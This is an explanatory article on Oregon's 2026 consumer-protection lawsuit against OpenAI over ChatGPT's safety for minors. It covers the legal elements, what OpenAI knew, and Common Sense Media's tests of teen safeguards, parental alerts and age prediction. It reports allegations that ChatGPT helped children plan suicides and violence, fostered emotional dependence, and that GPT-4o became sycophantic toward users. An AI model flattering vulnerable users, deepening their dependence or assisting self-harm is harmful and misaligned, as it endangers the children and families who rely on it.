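# Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT and the safety of children

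## The lawsuit and how a state consumer-protection case works

On 17 November 2026, Oregon attorney general Dan Rayfield sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in Multnomah County Circuit Court, the state trial court in Portland. Rayfield alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT to families as safe for minors although the company knew ChatGPT lacked the safeguards to protect them. The state argues that this broke the Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), Oregon's main consumer-protection law. In its 53-page complaint, the state demands at least $2.035 billion, additional civil penalties, and a court order for stronger protections.

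The claims in a complaint are allegations until a court finds them proved. OpenAI first responded the same day, in a statement quoted in *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), a report by the state's public broadcaster, OPB. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri wrote that OpenAI would keep building safeguards and that it favoured policies for the entire AI industry "and not just one company".

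ChatGPT answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce a likely continuation of what a person writes. Its replies depend on the wording of a question and the earlier conversation, so OpenAI cannot review each one in advance. The company relies instead on training and automatic filters, and much of the dispute is about how well these work when the user is a child.

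OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 if a parent or guardian consents. Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm this consent, according to OPB. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with added protections for minors that lets parents link their account to their teenager's. According to the complaint, hundreds of thousands of people in Oregon use ChatGPT, Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, an article for the local news site Daily Tidings. Megaw does not say how many of them are minors.

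OpenAI is a group of legal entities, and a plaintiff has to choose which ones to sue, because a judgment ordinarily binds only the parties to the case. Florida sued in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), names OpenAI Global, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc. It also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Press reports on the Oregon case call the defendant OpenAI, and neither OPB nor Megaw mentions a claim against Altman. This suggests that Oregon sued only the company, though a short news report can leave out a defendant.

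### Why Oregon sued

Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit. He attributed it to incidents across the country and to his office's concern that the technology was advancing faster than consumer protections. He said that ChatGPT had helped children plan suicides and commit acts of violence, and that OpenAI knew of the dangers. He also acknowledged that such tools could be "incredibly amazing if their promises come through". Because no Oregon incident prompted the case, it will depend less on one child's story than on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

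Rayfield declined to tell OPB whether OpenAI's products were involved in two recent attacks at Oregon schools, citing the ongoing investigation. In September a student released toxic chemicals at Benson High School, and in October a teenager shot and killed three children and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary in Bend. Rayfield's refusal to comment is not evidence either way. OPB reported nothing connecting ChatGPT to either attack, and its sources and Multnomah County prosecutors cited the influence of online extremist groups.

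Before the suit, Rayfield had pressed for regulation by other means. In September he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in a letter to congressional leaders that called for rules on the industry. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with a summary of his position that AI companies should not be left to police themselves.

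Rayfield launched the Keeping Kids Safe Initiative on the day he filed the complaint. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a statewide effort to protect Oregon's children "online and offline", and counts the lawsuit as part of it. The next steps under the initiative concerned Character.AI, a chatbot company whose users talk with invented characters and which was by then in bankruptcy. According to the department's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), Rayfield announced on 18 November that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of Character.AI users' chats and personal information.

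Five days later he challenged Character.AI's plan to auction its platform on 1 December. The sale would include the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), he objected that the terms did not require the buyer to protect those conversations.

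Some of the initiative's work began before the initiative was named. *Oregon sues OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging it endangered children, misled public* (Baumhardt, 2026) describes a similar suit against Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, as part of the initiative. Rayfield had announced a settlement with Meta in August, almost three months before the initiative had a name.

### What an attorney general can do that a family cannot

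Oregon's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, is elected to a four-year term and leads the Oregon Department of Justice, which serves as the state government's law firm, according to the department's *"DOJ and Me" Toolkit*. The attorney general also enforces the UTPA against businesses. In *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company*, Rayfield's predecessor, Rosenblum (2024), warned businesses, including AI companies, that the UTPA and the state's privacy and equality laws applied to them even though Oregon might have no laws with "AI" in the heading.

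The UTPA gives the attorney general powers that no private person has. Before suing, the office can serve an investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. States can also investigate together. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California led a joint inquiry into ChatGPT's effect on children, teenagers, older people and other vulnerable users. The inquiry covered the company's safeguards, its handling of data and how it keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

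The attorney general sues in the name of the state and does not have to represent anyone who has been injured. The office can ask for an injunction, a court order that protects every consumer in Oregon by requiring the business to do something or stop doing it. It can also ask the court to make the business pay the state a civil penalty as punishment for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law.

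A bereaved family has less scope to sue under the UTPA than the state does. The act allows private suits only by people who have lost money or property through the unlawful practice, and the death of a child who used a free account does not fit that description well. A family also cannot collect civil penalties, and would more naturally sue for wrongful death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a suit of this kind. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam. They sued on their own behalf and as his "successors-in-interest", which lets them pursue claims he could have brought had he lived. They rely mainly on product liability and negligence. Strict product liability makes a company liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while a negligence claim requires the plaintiffs to prove that it did not. Under either theory, the Raines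 must prove that ChatGPT was a cause of their son's death, which is hard to establish for any suicide.

Oregon's claim is different because a statement to consumers can be false whether or not anyone died after relying on it. But the state's suit will not establish whether OpenAI is responsible for a particular death, and a win would not by itself compensate a family in the Raines' position. The family also keeps control of its own case and can refuse a settlement that an attorney general would accept.

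### Private suits, class actions and criminal cases

When many people bring injury suits against the same company, courts often manage them together. In a February 2026 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California placed suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco in one coordinated proceeding. Coordination saves each court from hearing the same arguments about the same product, but the suits remain separate and their outcomes may differ.

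In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the outcome binds all class members who have not opted out. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding that the members' claims have enough in common for one trial to settle them. Buyers who paid the same price after reading the same advertisement may pass that test, but it would be much harder for families whose children died in different circumstances after different conversations. An attorney general does not need certification because the plaintiff is the state, not a class.

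All of these are civil cases. The plaintiff generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses may have to pay money and obey court orders. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison for a person or a criminal fine for a company.

Florida has filed a civil complaint seeking damages and an end to practices that the state calls deceptive, and its Office of Statewide Prosecution is running a separate criminal investigation. According to the Florida Attorney General, prosecutors opened that investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Oregon's suit is only civil. "Wilful" in its complaint is a term of consumer law, and a finding of wilfulness would not be a criminal conviction.

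### From complaint to judgment

Before suing under the UTPA, the attorney general must in most circumstances give the business written notice of the alleged violation. The business may then offer an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a signed promise to change its conduct that can end the matter without a suit. Otherwise, the state files a complaint and serves it on the business.

The defendant then has 30 days to respond. It may file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or it may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding whether to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a decision to let the case proceed does not mean the state has proved its allegations.

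OpenAI also has 30 days from service to try to move the case to federal court, a step known as removal. Companies often remove suits on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. OpenAI cannot use that ground here, because federal law does not treat a state as a citizen of any state. It would have to argue that Oregon's claims raise a question of federal law, or find some other basis. A federal judge who disagreed would send the case back to Portland with an order called a remand.

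The choice between state and federal court would affect how both sides prepare, since the case may depend on expert tests of a chatbot. Oregon's state courts have long let each side wait until trial to disclose its expert witnesses, whereas the federal rules require written reports from them beforehand.

If a case gets past these early motions, it enters discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This stage matters most for Oregon because the state says that OpenAI knew of the dangers, and the best evidence of what a company knew is usually in its internal messages and test results. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if the important facts are no longer in real dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial, and the loser can appeal the judgment.

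Many state suits never get that far, because the parties can settle at any stage. The Meta case ended in a settlement, which Rayfield announced on 26 August 2026. Meta must rebuild core parts of Instagram and Facebook around the safety of young users, and Oregon receives more than $125 million, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026). A settlement can bring a state money and changes to a product without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

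In early December 2026 the case against OpenAI was still at its first stage. News coverage had reported the complaint and OpenAI's press statement, but no answer, motion, removal or ruling. The lack of such reports means little, because OpenAI had until 17 December to respond even if Oregon served the complaint on the day it filed it.

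## What Oregon must prove: false assurances, unconscionable conduct and knowledge

Oregon's main claim against OpenAI is deception. It rests on four propositions:

1. OpenAI assured families that ChatGPT was safe for minors.
2. That assurance was false, or it left out defects that OpenAI knew about.
3. OpenAI gave it to consumers in Oregon, about goods or services that the UTPA covers.
4. OpenAI knew or should have known that it was breaking the law.

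Proving the first three would establish a violation and could support an injunction. Proving the fourth as well would make civil penalties possible. The state also accuses OpenAI of unconscionable conduct, a separate claim that does not require a false statement.

### The provisions

The UTPA forbids a long list of practices. Three of them match what Oregon alleges, and they differ in what the state has to prove about OpenAI's knowledge.

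| Provision | What it forbids | Must the state prove knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| ORS 646.608(1)(e) | Claiming that goods or services have characteristics, uses, benefits or qualities that they lack | No |
| ORS 646.608(1)(t) | Failing to disclose a known material defect when delivering goods or services | Yes, knowledge of the defect |
| ORS 646.607(1) | Using an unconscionable tactic in connection with selling, renting or disposing of goods or services | Usually, because the act's main examples involve a company that acts "knowingly" |

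Under ORS 646.608(2), a company can make a representation by words or conduct, including by failing to disclose a fact. Oregon can therefore argue that OpenAI described its protections but left out the gaps in them, even if OpenAI never called ChatGPT harmless.

ORS 646.605 sets the "should have known" test for a wilful violation, which is easier to meet than the everyday meaning of "wilful" suggests. In *State ex rel. Redden v. Discount Fabrics* (1980), the Oregon Supreme Court held that ordinary negligence is enough, so a business can act wilfully if it did not know its claim was untrue but should have known.

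OPB's account of the complaint names the act but not the paragraphs Oregon is suing under. It quotes the state's allegations that the violations were "willful" and amounted to an "unfair, unjust, shocking, and unconscionable outcome". That language suggests a claim under ORS 646.607(1). The allegation that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe fits best under paragraph (e). Oregon may also plead paragraph (t), which would fit its allegation that OpenAI knew ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards, but this is less certain.

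### The state's reading of the law in 2024

Oregon had set out much of this interpretation almost two years before it sued. In her December 2024 guidance on AI, Rosenblum wrote that the novelty or complexity of an AI system did not exempt its marketing, sale or use from the UTPA. She named ChatGPT among the programs that can produce unanticipated results.

Rosenblum warned that a developer could break the law by claiming that its system had a function it did not have, or by failing to tell users what it knew or had reason to know: that its product regularly generated false or misleading information. She added that a misrepresentation could be unlawful even if the company did not make it directly to the consumer. This matters for ChatGPT because parents may read an assurance about a product that only their children use.

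The guidance gives Oregon's case limited support. Rosenblum did not discuss children, suicide or parental controls, and a court will interpret the statute for itself. Her account of paragraph (t) also goes further than the text by including a company that "has reason to know" of a defect, while the text concerns a "known" defect. OpenAI can argue that the legislature required actual knowledge.

### What OpenAI told parents

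Rayfield told OPB that OpenAI continued to "look parents in the eyes and say this product is a safe product". OpenAI's published wording is more guarded. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which announced its first such controls, OpenAI invited parents to link their account to their teenager's and choose settings "for a safe, age-appropriate experience". Once either accepts the other's invitation to link accounts, OpenAI adds filters for material such as graphic content and violent roleplay, which the parent can switch off but the teenager cannot.

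The most specific promise in that announcement was about emergencies. OpenAI wrote that its systems would look for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and that a small team of specially trained people would review what they found. "If there are signs of acute distress, we will contact parents," the company wrote. It said it would do so by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents had opted out.

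OpenAI made broader claims when it launched the teen version on 18 August 2026. Under the heading "Stronger protections, on by default", *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) described safeguards designed to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content. OpenAI would automatically place users in this version if they gave an age between 13 and 17 or if its age-prediction system estimated that they were under 18. Parents with linked accounts would receive safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations", and OpenAI was adding notifications about eating disorders.

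Florida is challenging more general language. According to News From The States, its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page and the phrase "Built with safety in mind". The words "Not so." are the entire first numbered paragraph of the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

### Whether "safe" is a factual claim

A company does not break consumer law just by praising its product in vague terms. Courts call such praise puffery, and they usually ask whether a claim is definite enough to check against evidence. "Built with safety in mind" comes close to puffery because it describes the designers' intentions, and people who care about safety can still build an unsafe product.

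Another example is "industry leading," which Pusateri called OpenAI's age-specific protections after Oregon sued, according to *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (Nair, 2026), an article in the little-known online magazine Kaleido that is based on a reading of the complaint. A court could compare OpenAI's protections with those of its competitors, but it would first have to decide which protections count and how much weight to give each. Even if OpenAI led the industry, its product might still be unsafe for children.

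The word "safe" is harder to classify. Someone who reads that a ladder is safe expects the rungs to hold, though not that falling is impossible. The equivalent for a chatbot might be that it will not help a child plan a suicide. OpenAI can argue that no accepted rate of failures per million conversations makes a chatbot unsafe, so a court has no standard for judging the word. Oregon can answer that parents would at least expect the protections OpenAI described to work.

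That answer is strongest where OpenAI made a specific claim. A court can check whether the teen version's protections were on by default, whether the company moved users who said they were 13 into it, and whether it contacted parents when its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. Oregon is therefore more likely to prove the first proposition if it relies on these specific claims than on the general impression that ChatGPT was safe.

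According to a remark in The Journal's report on the launch, the idea behind the teen version is to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental ...". If the speaker had authority to speak for OpenAI, Oregon could use the remark to argue that the company offered safety to every teenager, including those whose parents never linked an account. But the remark states an aim, and failing to meet it would not by itself show that OpenAI had lied about it.

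### Whether a warning cures the assurance

OpenAI can reply that it told parents about the limits. In the 2025 announcement, it wrote that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and that someone could intentionally bypass them. It also wrote that "No system is perfect". Both warnings appear in the main text, where a parent reading about the controls would see them.

But a warning protects a company only if it covers the failure that occurred. The warning about guardrails concerns people who try to evade them. A parent who read it would not learn that the system might miss a teenager talking openly about suicide.

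OpenAI said that "no system is perfect" and that it might sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, which it thought was better than staying silent. A parent could reasonably conclude from this that the system would send too many alerts, whereas Oregon alleges that it sent too few.

OpenAI's 2026 wording gives it a better defence. Parents can tell from the phrase "limited high-risk situations" that they won't be notified about every worrying conversation, but not that a notification may fail to arrive in a situation that qualifies. Nair reports that OpenAI also said "no system can be perfect" in its response to the October lawsuits, but a statement to journalists does little to correct what parents had already read on a product page.

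Similarly, under federal advertising law, an accurate qualification does not excuse an advertisement whose overall message misleads people. Federal cases do not bind an Oregon court applying the UTPA, but the act's treatment of omissions raises much the same question of what a reasonable parent would have understood after reading both the promise and the warning.

### Whether the act covers a free chatbot

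Many people use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI might argue that a consumer-sales law does not apply to something nobody bought.

The text of the act mostly favours the state. It defines goods and services as those that people obtain, or may obtain, primarily for personal, family or household purposes, and a person can obtain a service without buying it. Its definition of trade and commerce includes distributing goods or services "by sale, rental or otherwise". That definition also covers business that directly or indirectly affects the people of Oregon, so the state should have little trouble showing that the act applies to assurances OpenAI published online for families everywhere.

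OpenAI has a better argument against the unconscionability claim, but only for free accounts. ORS 646.607(1) concerns tactics in connection with "selling, renting or disposing of" goods or services, and a free account involves neither a sale nor a rental. The state would have to persuade the court that a company disposes of a service when it gives people access to it, or that OpenAI uses free accounts to sell subscriptions.

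Paragraph (t) poses a different problem because it requires disclosure at the time of "tender or delivery". For ChatGPT, delivery could mean the moment a person opens an account, or it could happen again each time the person uses the service. Under the first reading, OpenAI would not have had to disclose a defect under this paragraph to people who signed up before it learned of the defect. The second reading would help Oregon more, and it suits a service that OpenAI constantly changes.

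Oregon has used the UTPA against a free app before. It sued TikTok under ORS 646.608 in the same Multnomah County court, alleging in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) that excessive use of social media was driving a mental health crisis among young people. The filing shows that Oregon interpreted the act as covering free apps before it sued OpenAI, but it does not show that the courts agree.

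### Whether the assurance must have influenced anyone

Oregon does not have to prove under paragraph (e) that anyone relied on a false statement. The Oregon Supreme Court settled this in 2023 in *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Living Essentials*. OpenAI therefore could not defeat the claim by proving that hardly any parents in Oregon read its safety pages before their children started using ChatGPT. That proof could defeat an ordinary fraud claim, which requires the plaintiff to show reliance.

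Living Essentials sells 5-hour Energy, a caffeinated drink. Oregon sued the company and an affiliate over their advertising, including claims that ingredients other than caffeine gave people energy and alertness, and a campaign about doctors' opinions of the drink. The state relied on paragraph (e) and paragraph (b), which concerns confusion about matters such as sponsorship and approval.

The trial court ruled for the companies, and the Court of Appeals affirmed. Both courts required the state to show that a misrepresentation was material, meaning that it was likely to matter to consumers deciding what to buy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that neither paragraph contains this requirement and that courts do not need to add it to save the provisions from a general challenge under the free-speech guarantees of the state and federal constitutions. The court did not decide that the advertisements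 were false, and it sent the case back for further proceedings.

This ruling means Oregon does not have to find parents who chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's assurances, or show that the assurances were likely to sway them. Under ORS 646.608(3), it also does not have to prove actual confusion or misunderstanding. It still has to prove that OpenAI made a representation and that it was false.

*Living Essentials* helps the state less under paragraph (t), which includes the word "material", so a defect that no parent would care about does not count. The effect of the assurances on families may matter again when the court considers monetary relief, since a judge calculating what consumers lost may ask what they would have done if OpenAI had told them more.

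Private plaintiffs have a harder task because they must trace a loss to the violation. In *Pearson v. Philip Morris* (2015), smokers who bought Marlboro Lights sued under the UTPA over the suggestion that "light" cigarettes delivered less tar and nicotine. The Oregon Supreme Court concluded that, under the theories the smokers had put forward, they had to prove reliance. A parent who sued OpenAI over the same safety pages might also have to prove reliance, but the attorney general would not.

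### A promise of alerts that reach only some parents

In a hypothetical case, a mother reads that a chatbot company will contact parents if a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and she links her account to her son's that evening. An hour later, he tells the chatbot that he is thinking about suicide, and she receives no alert. The company would have sent one if he had written the same words on an older account.

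Oregon's allegations are similar. According to Nair, the state relies heavily on an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its testers could trigger alerts only on much older accounts with weeks of conversations on the same topics. OpenAI said that alerts may take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, and that a technical fault could have added to the delay.

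The mother has a good argument that the promise was false. The company made no exception for new accounts, so she would expect the alerts to work as soon as she had linked hers. The company could reply that it was describing how the feature generally works. A carmaker that advertises airbags does not make a false claim each time one fails. But this comparison helps the company only if the failure was isolated. If every new account goes without alerts for several hours, the company's description is wrong for every parent who has just signed up.

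Whether OpenAI knew about the waiting period depends on what caused it. If the company's engineers built it in, the company knew about it and did not disclose it, which could violate paragraph (t) as well as paragraph (e). The omission would probably be material. Parents cannot read a teenager's chats through ChatGPT's parental controls, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, so an alert may be the only sign of danger they receive.

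If the cause was a bug that nobody at the company had noticed, paragraph (t) would fit poorly. The state could still argue under paragraph (e) that the service lacked a feature the company had advertised. To collect penalties, it would have to show that the company should have known about the bug. If a company tells parents to count on an alert about suicidal teenagers, a court might well expect it to have tested the alert on a new account first.

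Whether the promise was false is harder to judge if the alerts work on accounts of every age but miss some conversations. Few people would call it false if the system missed one dangerous conversation in a thousand, but most would if it missed half. Between those rates, the answer depends on figures that only OpenAI has. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed several of them when the product came out: how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, how long notifications took to arrive, and how often the system failed to send one.

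A father who never linked his account has a weaker case, because OpenAI told parents that the alerts required a link. The complaint quotes a help page on which OpenAI tells parents they can "optionally link accounts", Nair reports, and the state argues that the alerts may therefore reach no one. OpenAI can cite the same page as evidence that it disclosed the condition. Oregon's better argument about unlinked accounts is that OpenAI presented the teen version as protective on its own, and that argument depends on how well the default safeguards work.

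### Unconscionable conduct

A business that never deceives customers about what it sells can still violate ORS 646.607(1), because unconscionability concerns how the company treats them.

Unconscionable tactics under the act include knowingly taking advantage of a customer's physical infirmity, ignorance or illiteracy, and knowingly letting a customer enter into a transaction that brings them no material benefit, but the list is not complete. In her 2024 guidance, Rosenblum described the other prohibited tactics as those that are "unfair, unjust or shocking to the conscience", and the complaint against OpenAI uses nearly the same words.

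Oregon seems to argue that OpenAI exploited children's immaturity. The Oregon Department of Justice alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to feel human, and that this hooks children into an emotional dependence that can harm those who are already vulnerable. Rayfield accused the company of "putting profits ahead of children's safety". On this theory, a child's inexperience plays the same role as the ignorance or illiteracy in the statute's examples, and OpenAI's conduct was unconscionable because the company knew of that inexperience.

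OpenAI could reply that the second example does not fit, because a chatbot that helps with algebra brings its users a material benefit. It could also point to its rules for users under 18. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Oregon could argue that these rules show OpenAI recognised the risk of emotional dependence. But they also suggest that OpenAI was trying to reduce the dependence that the state accuses it of exploiting.

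The wording of the statute gives OpenAI another argument. ORS 646.607(1) forbids an unconscionable "tactic", while the passage of the complaint that OPB quotes refers to an unconscionable "outcome". A terrible outcome does not prove that a company used an unconscionable tactic. Oregon would need to identify something OpenAI did, such as encouraging teenagers to keep talking when it knew that long conversations put them at risk, and connect it to how the company supplied the service.

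Oregon accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" endangering teenagers. The UTPA has no separate rule against endangering children, but the word "knowingly" matters because it fits the act's examples of unconscionable tactics, the known defect in paragraph (t), and the wilfulness required for penalties. Because endangerment means exposing someone to a risk, Oregon can try to prove it without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death.

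### What OpenAI knew

Much of the evidence Oregon has described publicly was available to anyone. In announcing the suit, the Oregon Department of Justice cited multiple studies in which ChatGPT gave children harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. It also said that conversations with ChatGPT had precipitated suicides among young people. If OpenAI knew of those studies and deaths, it had reason to examine its safeguards, but they do not by themselves prove that it knew a particular assurance was false.

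According to Nair, the state also alleges that until August 2026 OpenAI did not verify at sign-up the parental consent that its policies required for minors, and that a phone number or email address was enough to open an account. If so, OpenAI would have known, because a company knows what its sign-up process checks, and Oregon would not need a leaked memo to prove it. It would be harder to show that OpenAI led parents to believe it verified their consent.

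OpenAI's own statements may be more damaging than outside studies. In August 2025, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Its parental-controls announcement a month later did not repeat that warning. The UTPA can cover this kind of omission. OpenAI had identified a weakness that could affect a teenager who talked to ChatGPT for hours, and a parent who read only the new announcement would not have learned of it. OpenAI can answer that it had already disclosed the weakness and that the alerts were part of its effort to deal with it.

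Two months after the post, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covered users of all ages. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so OpenAI knew such conversations were happening on a very large scale.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida cites OpenAI's acknowledgement in April 2025 that its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update that caused the problem within days. Florida can argue that the company knew its chatbot might reinforce a vulnerable person's worst ideas, while OpenAI can argue that it found, admitted and fixed the fault, as a responsible company should.

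OpenAI also had warnings from outside testers. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the original parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in age checks, delays in enforcing settings and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic. Those results make it harder for OpenAI to say that it had no reason to look for such problems, though they do not show how the teen version performed after its launch nine months later.

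OpenAI can argue in response that knowing about a risk is different from knowing that a statement is false. A car manufacturer that knows people will die in its cars does not lie when it advertises their safety features. Earlier lawsuits made OpenAI aware of allegations, not of court findings. The company can also point to the advice it took. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it had worked with Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it quoted a Common Sense director who called the controls "a good starting point". Consulting critics and regulators makes a company look less like one that set out to mislead parents, although their involvement does not make its later statements true.

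To win penalties, the state must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation, as ORS 646.605 requires. Rosenblum's 2024 guidance helps the state because in it she told AI companies that they could break the law by overstating what a product did or hiding its known defects. OpenAI could reply that general advice about accuracy gave it no notice that a safety page containing warnings was unlawful. That reply is less persuasive under the negligence standard in *Discount Fabrics* if OpenAI should have known that the page was false.

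Oregon has to show what OpenAI knew each time it made or repeated an assurance. Common Sense published its findings about missing alerts on 7 October 2026, almost six weeks before Oregon sued. If OpenAI kept promising alerts during that time without correcting the description, it could not easily say that it was unaware of the problem. For the August launch announcement, Oregon needs earlier evidence, such as results from any tests OpenAI ran on newly linked accounts before it offered the alerts to parents.

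## Whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work

A 13-year-old who opens a ChatGPT account has to state an age and needs a parent's permission. OpenAI then limits what the chatbot will discuss, and a parent can link an account to control some settings and receive alerts. A child who claims to be an adult does not get most of these safeguards unless OpenAI's age-prediction system identifies the child as a minor. Oregon alleges failures in nearly all of these protections, relying heavily on tests that Common Sense Media published in October 2026.

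### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT

Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the tests. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts (messages to the chatbot), according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They repeated the same prompts on similar accounts to look for changes after the launch.

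Before the launch, the testers used paid accounts for invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent and invented 17-year-olds without one. Afterwards, they added free accounts and other ages from 13 to 17, and separately tested accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mostly kept the default settings.

The mental health tests used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers recorded whether each response named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult. Encouragement to tell a trusted adult did not count as a crisis resource. Separately, at least three clinical experts judged the quality of the responses to each prompt.

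The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings. It based the rating on how severe and likely it judged each harm to be, rather than averaging the scores. A court would probably learn more from the counts behind the rating than from the rating itself.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so a difference in the counts need not come from the teen version. The institute did not test voice conversations or measure how often its scorers agreed with one another. It showed OpenAI a draft and made the corrections it thought were warranted.

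Common Sense receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report. This funding gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failures, but it also campaigns on children's use of technology and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product is safe.

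### Stated age and parental consent

CBS News reported that in August 2025, people could sign up for ChatGPT by entering a birth date that made them at least 13, or use a limited guest account without giving an age. A year later, the institute's testers still only had to state an age, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove it with a document or through an outside verification service.

Teenagers need only state their true age to get the teen protections. OpenAI began moving eligible accounts to the teen version on 18 August 2026 and expected to finish in Australia on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). The testers confirmed that their teen accounts had the new version before repeating the prompts, but they found no meaningful difference between ChatGPT's responses to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

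The parental consent rule is easier to evade. Oregon alleges that sign-up does not verify a parent's permission, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found the same. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's does not solve this, because it is optional. The main federal law on children's online privacy requires parental consent only for children under 13, so for a 13-year-old the requirement comes from OpenAI's own policy.

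### Age prediction

A child who enters an adult's birth date avoids the teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI tries to address this by predicting users' ages. When it announced parental controls in 2025, it wrote that if it was unsure of someone's age, it would "take the safer route and apply teen settings proactively". In January 2026 it said it would automatically give suspected minors an under-18 experience. A machine-learning model estimates a user's age from the stated age, the age of the account, the hours of activity, patterns of use and the topics of conversation.

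The institute tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed middle-school homework, locker combinations, summer camps and needing their parents' permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, once stating the age correctly, but no account moved to the teen version.

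According to Megaw, Oregon cites this test in questioning whether OpenAI can reliably identify younger users. In *Not safe for kids* (2026), an Axios article, Fried reports that OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a user's word, and that an age prediction can take up to two weeks. The company says that in the meantime it adds content protections that are weaker than those in the teen version.

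The testers stopped after half that time, so the accounts might still have switched to the teen version later. But the test showed that a child could tell ChatGPT their age and go at least a week without that version. OpenAI says the delay is deliberate. The testers also saw no sign of the interim protections, though their conversations about lockers and summer camps may not have contained anything to block.

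If ChatGPT mentions that a user is 13, a parent could easily assume that the teen protections are on when they are not.

### Stricter age checks and privacy

OpenAI could require everyone to prove their age with an identity document. That would make lying about age harder, but adults would have to hand over sensitive information to use a chatbot, and many 13-year-olds have no suitable document. Age prediction avoids a universal identity check, but OpenAI has to analyse when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about.

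The system also misclassifies adults. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are minors. If the system caught 90 percent of the minors and mistook 5 percent of the adults for minors, it would place 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version. If OpenAI adjusted the system to catch 99 minors, but it then mistook 20 percent of the adults, the teen version would have 99 minors and 180 adults. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so an error affecting 1 percent of them would reach about 10 million people.

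Adults can leave the teen version by verifying their age through an outside service. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, tells adults to allow up to an hour after verification for the change. If OpenAI is more cautious about minors, more adults must choose between accepting the restrictions and going through an identity check.

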